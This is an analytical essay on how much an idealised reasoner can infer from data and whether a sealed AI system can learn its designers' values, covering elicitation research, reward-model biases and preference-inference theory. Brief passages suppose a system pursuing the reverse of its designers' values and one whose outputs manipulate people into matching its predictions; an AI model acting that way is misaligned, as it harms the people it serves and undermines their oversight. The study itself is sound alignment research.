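Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, argued in the story *That Alien Message* (2008) that people greatly underestimate what an ideal reasoner could infer. In the story, humans have an average IQ of 140 and notice stars changing in brightness in a pattern that transmits one bit per second. They receive a grid of about 4.2 million bits, then have ten years to study it before the next one. Some of them think the first grid may be a projection of objects in five-dimensional space. The second grid supports this idea, and the third provides information about acceleration. By the fifth, the grids look almost exactly as they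 predicted.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as its favourite. He adds that it might think of the theory after one frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

He accepts that there are limits. If hypotheses with a total probability of p predict that the next bit will be 1, and the rest predict 0, the share that survives is on average

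p² + (1 − p)²

which is never less than one half. Repetition adds nothing, and neither does a bit unrelated to the question. Yudkowsky's point is that these limits lie far above anything people have achieved.

Measuring acceleration takes at least three frames, since two give only a speed. At 30 frames a second, gravity makes a falling apple travel about 1.1 centimetres further in each interval than in the one before, which a webcam could detect.

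In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal concluded that the claim was wrong or at least misleading. The first few frames rule out many possible worlds. A program might infer from them that the red patch is a solid object moving in three dimensions. But later frames soon become less informative, and the twenty-first adds little to the first twenty.

The acceleration also has many possible explanations. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen mass about 10^25 times larger than anything in the picture. Even a reasoner that accepted such a mass would have to compare the force at different distances to find the inverse-square law. Under that law, the acceleration changes by about three parts in ten million over a one-metre drop, far too little for a webcam to measure.

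Watching two apples would not help, because the gravity between them is too weak to notice. If they weigh 100 grams each and hang half a metre apart, gravity moves each one about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because of a slip, but this does not affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on them several billion times harder than this gravity does. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a specially built balance, heavy balls and a shield against the wind.

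The differences between Newton's theory and Einstein's are harder still to observe. The evidence that historically distinguished them included a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century and the bending of starlight near the sun. titotal also reveals that the apple and grass pictures in the article are computer graphics, made with code that included neither theory.

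### What more intelligence could settle

Part of the dispute is about what the claim means. titotal takes it to mean that the frames would make Newtonian gravity very probable and general relativity reasonably likely. If it means only that general relativity would be on the list, an ideal reasoner doesn't need the apple, because Solomonoff induction includes every computable hypothesis before any data arrive. The useful question is how much the frames change the odds. For two theories A and B and data D, Bayes' rule gives

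P(A|D) / P(B|D) = P(A)/P(B) · P(D|A)/P(D|B)

If both theories predict the same frames, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. If general relativity took 100 bits more to state than Newton's theory, it would start out 2^100 times less likely and stay that way no matter how many falling apples the program saw. On this part of the disagreement, titotal is right that no amount of intelligence can replace the missing observations.

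The starting odds are less clear. General relativity is short to state for someone who already knows the mathematics of curved space. An ideal reasoner could also ask which simple laws would produce a world with apples and cameras. Yudkowsky imagines using infinite computing power to simulate every simple universe and look for ones that match the data. This search might extract far more from a picture than its visible motions suggest, although it would also have to consider worlds in which someone had drawn the apple. Nobody has worked out how far a physical machine with limited computing power could get with this method.

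A system can also fail to find a law that its data determine. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that followed Newton's laws. The model came up with a different, incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system. Orbits at different distances show how gravity weakens with distance, so the model probably lacked a good method rather than enough information.

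People have the same trouble with puzzles. A fairly short program generated the file in *Challenge*, but the file's creator expected nobody to find it. The European Space Agency reports that in June 2024, Ken and Keli Chaffin decoded a simulated alien message after running simulations for days. The message showed five amino acids, which they recognized because they already knew what molecular diagrams look like.

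Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that Einstein had too few observations to reach general relativity by generalizing from data, and that language models cannot make the required leap to new axioms. The first claim is compatible with the counting argument, because a reasoner who strongly favours simple laws needs few observations. The second concerns how language models search for hypotheses. 张 describes a test in which Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and told it about experiments and ideas that had led to modern physics. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed. A test of one such model is weak evidence about what larger ones can do.

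A system that can choose its own experiments has an advantage over one that can only observe, because it can look for cases where its remaining hypotheses disagree. In each of ARIA's invented worlds, agents had between three and six simulated instruments and about five hidden rules to find. The rules were deliberately unlike those on Earth, so the models could not recall them from training and had to use the instruments. In the best of three attempts, GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Neither model found more than three in the physics, ecology and genetics worlds.

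## Whether a sealed system can learn its designers' values

An agent in an invented world can run experiments to find the rules, but a sealed system can't ask its designers questions. Suppose that before sealing the system, the designers wrote 1,000 yes-or-no questions about values, such as whether a doctor may lie to comfort a dying patient. They stored the questions in its memory but withheld their answers. This gives a definite target, the string of 1,000 answers.

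Suppose also that 900 of the answers follow from a pattern that takes 200 bits to describe, including which questions it covers. The other 100 are independent of the pattern and of each other, as if the designers had tossed a coin for each one. All the answers together then have a complexity of only about 300 bits.

A sealed system that holds the pattern can work out 900 answers and will guess about half of the other 100 correctly, so it scores about 95%. Its chance of guessing all 100 is about 2^−100, however long it computes. Despite its high score, the system lacks a third of the information in the answers. The missing information could include the answers to the questions that matter most, such as what the system may do to someone who tries to switch it off.

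Each further answer from the designers supplies at most one bit, and an answer that follows from the pattern supplies none, so the designers would have to answer the 100 independent questions one by one. Most real answers fall somewhere in between. If the system can predict an answer with a well-founded confidence of 90%, the answer supplies about 0.47 bits on average.

A program with no human data can only guess, so it will get about 500 answers right, and its chance of reaching 600 is about one in seven billion. It could simulate every possible kind of mind, but nothing in the simulation would show which kind the designers have. The questions help a little, since a list full of questions about promises suggests that the designers make promises. A program that worked out how evolution operates might also guess that they dislike pain. Inferences like these could recover part of the 200-bit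 pattern, but none of the 100 independent answers.

### Values in a model trained on human text

A language model starts with far more information about its designers' values than a system with no training data. Its training data include advice columns, court judgments and family quarrels, so its weights probably contain most of the pattern in those values. How to extract that pattern without already knowing the values is an open question.

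In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had pretrained models label statements as true or false with no answer key. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for the labels y₁, y₂, … that give the highest value of

α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled statements) − number of contradictions

where xᵢ is a statement, P is the model's probability and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is high if the model can predict each label from the others, which tends to happen when the labels all express one concept. The second penalizes contradictions, such as calling A better than B and B better than A. Without it, the search can end with the same label on every statement, which is very predictable and useless.

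There are too many possible labellings to try them all, so the search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks a statement, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early on it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so that it can recover from a bad start.

Llama 3 models trained on these labels scored 90.9% at recognizing common misconceptions, compared with 92.0% for models trained on the correct labels. At checking school mathematics, they scored 77.0% and 78.1% respectively. At judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, models trained on ICM's labels scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on labels from human annotators. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model (a model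 that scores replies) built from ICM labels. On average it did about as well as an assistant trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

People still had to tell the model what to look for. For the assistant, they did this with one sentence asking whether one output was more helpful, harmless and honest than another. The sentence contains few bits, but it picks out a concept the weights already encode.

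Wen and colleagues also designed a task with no such concept to pick out. They imagined that they preferred poems that mention the sun, and asked a Llama model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The preference was like one of the 100 independent answers, and no search through the model's own judgments could find it. Telling the model the preference in one sentence would probably have been enough.

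*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of when such methods work. Labels that the model gives probability P take log 1/P bits to describe, so the most coherent labels also have the shortest description. The paper proves that such self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model already approximates the source of the data well.

For the 100 independent questions, a well-calibrated model gives each answer a probability of one half. Each of the 2^100 possible sets of answers then takes 100 bits to encode, so by this measure none is more coherent than another. A model biased toward certain answers will choose those, and they may look more coherent than the true ones.

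### Tests on moral questions

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to moral judgements. On a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced opinions about everyday conduct, its labels agreed with the human ones at least 81% of the time for all four models tested. On commonsense morality questions from a second collection, ETHICS, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 67% to 96%. Questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant were harder. Mistral-7B's accuracy on these rose from 49% to 60%, and Llama-3.1-70B's rose from 76% to 82%.

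ICM also made the models more consistent in affirming human rights. Alizadeh and colleagues combined 38 statements of human rights with 213 social identities and counted how often a model failed to affirm a right. Pretrained models failed in 12.0% of cases, chat models in 9.9%, and models with ICM in 4.1%.

These results suggest that models have learned a good deal about common moral opinion. They are weaker evidence about contested questions, because ETHICS leaves out ambiguous items and keeps those on which most annotators agreed. In terms of the 1,000 questions, such a test draws almost entirely on the 900. The annotators lived in the United States, Canada and Britain, and designers elsewhere might answer differently.

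The most salient concept for a model may not be the one its designers asked about. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested elicitation methods on political statements that a fact-checking site had rated. The statements' truth was unrelated to their political leaning. Most methods sorted them by leaning even when the prompt was about truth. The tests included a method that needs less compute than ICM and produces labels of similar accuracy, but not ICM itself.

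A second test mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions. The right response was to be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions, but no method did this reliably. A sealed system with the same weakness could not identify which of its 1,000 answers were guesses, so it could not be more careful with those.

Another gap is that some of the methods find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones, but can't tell which end is true. Canavan and colleagues chose whichever end gave the better score on the test. This choice takes only one bit of outside information, but a system that chose the wrong end could get nearly every answer wrong.

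### Whose values the text contains

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that models retain different values from pretraining. When a prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, in one word, a reward model based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one based on Meta's Llama preferred "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same human preferences.

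Among ten leading reward models, those based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The pretrained models already differed in this way before any preference training. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, they found the difference surprisingly durable.

Both companies trained their models on huge amounts of human text, yet at least one of these leanings must be wrong for any particular group of designers. A model's weights contain information about the values of many people. Identifying one person out of eight billion takes only 33 bits, but this helps only if the weights contain that person's answers or information from which those answers follow.

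### Written principles

Designers can also write down what they want before they seal the system. A document of 2,000 words, or about 12,000 characters, takes around 15,000 bits with a model that needs 1.2 bits per character, like the one trained on text up to 1913. The 100 independent answers would fit into 13 bytes. Space is therefore not an obstacle, but the designers have to know which questions to answer and how to answer them.

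Most of the meaning of such a document comes from the model that reads it. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small add-ons for language models on synthetic text about following a constitution (a written list of principles). The text contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), but the add-ons made the models better at resisting jailbreaks, especially in long conversations. The models themselves must have connected the principles to the attacks. A stronger setting of the add-ons also makes a model less willing to comply with harmless requests.

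*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to apply principles without teaching it a fixed set. The model drafts a reply, criticizes it against each principle and revises it. Each training prompt came with principles chosen at random from a large pool that people had proposed, and the trained model could also apply principles it had never seen. Designers could therefore teach a system to follow instructions first and decide on the instructions later, as long as they decide before sealing it.

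The principles have to come from people. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), for instance, derives them from the reasons and values that people give. Wen and colleagues expect to combine ICM with a human-written constitution, and they want people to check that the model interprets it as intended. That check is also an external signal. If the designers and the model understand "harm" differently, more thinking inside the sealed system may only lead the model to apply the wrong concept more consistently.

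### A definition in place of the answers

The designers could define their answers as the result of a computation instead of listing them. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) illustrates the idea with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were".

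*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) made a related idea more precise by defining the AI's goal in terms of whatever values a simulated human would eventually settle on in a hypothetical environment with enormous resources. Christiano did not consider this an adequate way to control an AI, but thought it was the first precisely specified goal that was not obviously terrible. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* summarizes the general approach by defining the value of a possible world as how good the article's author would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection".

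Let d be the human data, such as a detailed scan of a designer's brain, and let E be the procedure for extrapolating from it. If the procedure finishes, the answers are y = E(d), and

K(y|E,d) ≤ c

Like a computer that has an RSA public key, a sealed system that contains both E and d lacks only the computation.

A sealed system needs human data to learn its designers' values. The phrase "whatever my designers would want on reflection" defines those values, but it takes up fewer than 400 bits in plain text, and expressing the idea uses almost all of them, which leaves almost none to describe what the designers would want. With the phrase but no human data, a sealed system would know where the answers are but have no way to look them up. A model trained on human text has some of the information it needs, but not all of it, because text is an incomplete record of the minds that produced it.

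Nobody knows how much computation an idealized reflection would take. Yudkowsky thought it hopeless to write the procedure as an ordinary program and wanted a capable AI to approximate it. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists this difficulty and the possibility that human values may not converge as the proposal's two main problems. According to the wiki, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as it came out.

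The result may also depend on details that the definition doesn't specify. Yudkowsky expected that different possible future versions of Fred would probably write different AIs. If the order in which Fred hears two arguments affects his conclusion, someone has to choose the order, and that choice becomes part of the starting information.

Yudkowsky proposed that a young AI facing this kind of unpredictability should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down, rather than guess. A sealed system can leave the problem pending, suspend itself or shut down, but it cannot call a programmer, and only that call would supply the missing answer.

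### Behaviour without motives

All these approaches infer what people value from what they say or do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour is not enough to establish what the person wants.

They describe behaviour by a policy π, which gives the person's action in every possible situation. A reward function R scores each action in each situation from −1 to 1, and represents what the person wants. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The pair (p,R) fits the person if

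p(R) = π

Any reward function fits a person's behavior if it is paired with a suitable planner. For example, a woman who orders tea every morning may like tea and choose well. She may also hate tea and always choose what she likes least, or want nothing and order tea by reflex. All three explanations predict her orders perfectly, so watching her order on more mornings won't show which one is right.

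Armstrong and Mindermann build the same three accounts for any policy π. In the first, the reward R is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. In the second, the reward is −R and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. In the third, the reward is always zero, and the planner ignores it and outputs π.

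One might hope that the true account is much simpler than these, but it can't be. Anyone with a pair that fits can apply p to R and get the policy, so for every such pair

K(p,R) ≥ K(π) − c

A short program can also construct each of the three odd pairs from π, so each has complexity at most K(π) + c and is therefore within a constant of the simplest pair possible. Using Levin's Kt, which also counts running time, doesn't help. The reflex account, for example, takes hardly any longer to run than the policy itself.

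Even someone who has found the true pair (p, R) faces a further problem. Let −p be the planner that does with R what p does with −R. The two reversals cancel, so (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R) and is about as simple. A system that settled on (−p, −R) would predict its designers' behaviour perfectly and then work towards the opposite of what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a system does, some reward function that fits the observed behaviour makes its loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

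### How much is missing

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a reasonable pair is more complex than the three odd ones, because it has to separate biases from preferences. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Most observers would call that a bias, but the policy specifies only how much people would pay. This part of the argument is informal, since nobody has an exact definition of "reasonable".

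Some critics reply that the same argument would show that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics, because one could account for every event with an empty initial state and a law that lists them all. Few people accept that conclusion. The critics add that complicated values might still be part of the simplest way to produce complicated behaviour.

The second reply is fair, and it leaves open whether the reasonable pair is among the simplest. Even if it is, the reversed pair remains a problem. A physicist can use either of two theories that predict the same events, but a system that will act on R can't treat R and −R as interchangeable.

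One bit is enough to choose between a pair and its reverse, and two bits can distinguish the reasonable account from the three odd ones. But other odd accounts would remain, such as one in which the tea drinker acts by reflex on weekdays and out of perverse hatred at weekends. Excluding every such mixture takes more information.

How much more depends on the assumptions needed to get from behaviour to values, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. If a program α containing them can compute R from π, then

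K(R|π) ≤ K(α) + c

A follow-up, *"Normative assumptions" need not be complex*, argues that α could be much simpler than the values it extracts. α only has to work on humans, so it can include facts about how humans think. A sealed system with a complete record of its designers' behaviour might therefore be missing very little information, but it could not produce that information by studying the record for longer.

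Observing a person's thought process could supply some of the information about their values that their behaviour leaves out. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob has been playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Either goal would explain her call, although for this hand they are exact opposites. If we could see that her decision used only the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would need to know which signals in her brain stand for the cards, and recordings of her behaviour may not tell us.

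People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Human text is full of such judgements, such as that someone who ran for a train and missed it had wanted to catch it. A model trained on text can learn to judge motives as people do, which gives it a large advantage over a system that has only recordings of people's movements. But these judgements vary between cultures, and people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions, so someone still has to decide whose judgements count and in what circumstances.

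The 1,000 answers avoid part of this problem because answering a question is behaviour. A complete policy would include every answer the designers would give, in any mood and to any wording of a question. The problem remains if an answer is a mistake, or if the designers say what they think they ought to say. A system could then match all 1,000 answers and still be wrong about what the designers value.

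### Moral truths

Some philosophers hold that reason alone can establish moral truths, as it establishes theorems. If they are right, Levin's law would not prevent a sealed system from finding those truths, just as it does not prevent one from finding good chess moves, though the search might take a very long time.

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes a view in which asking what is right means asking for the output of a logical function that extrapolates our way of making decisions. The answers are as fixed as theorems, but the function includes a description of us, so a system without that description could not compute them.

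On either view, what these particular designers want is a fact about them. A system might prove that eating meat is wrong without knowing whether its designers agree. If the designers reason well, their answers will share information with the moral truths, much as AlphaZero's play shares information with human opening books. A program that had never encountered human data could then work out part of the 200-bit pattern. But it could not tell which part, because it would have none of the designers' answers to compare with its own.

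### Preferences formed after sealing

The designers will keep changing their minds. Suppose the system starts with all 1,000 correct answers, and over the next ten years 20 of them change for reasons nobody could have foreseen. The system still scores 98%, but there are about 2^138 ways to choose 20 questions out of 1,000, so it now lacks about 138 bits of information. That is more than the 100 independent answers contained. Checking a single question would supply only about 0.14 bits on average, because the answer has probably stayed the same.

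A sealed system can still predict some changes in its designers' values. If the designers would reject one of their answers after hearing a certain argument, and the system has enough information about them to work this out, then its starting information already included the new answer. A model sealed with text up to 1913 might have predicted some of the rights in the Universal Declaration of 1948, such as women's right to vote, since people were already campaigning for it. It could not have known about wishes that arose from unforeseeable events.

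Some wishes are only partly predictable. In Yudkowsky's example, someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. If that depends on random events that haven't happened yet, even a perfect brain scan cannot improve the prediction, and finding out tomorrow whether they want one supplies about 0.88 bits on average. Where humanity's future choices are unpredictable in this way, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. He also wanted it to require much stronger evidence to steer people towards a particular future than to prevent something they would regret. A sealed system can follow both rules, even though it will never learn what people decided.

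One exception is a system that receives nothing but can still send messages out. If the designers read its output and come to agree with it, their new values will match its predictions, as when a partner in the signal game switches to the agent's signal. This is consistent with Levin's law, because only the designers' values have changed. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar effect in advertising, where a program shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products.
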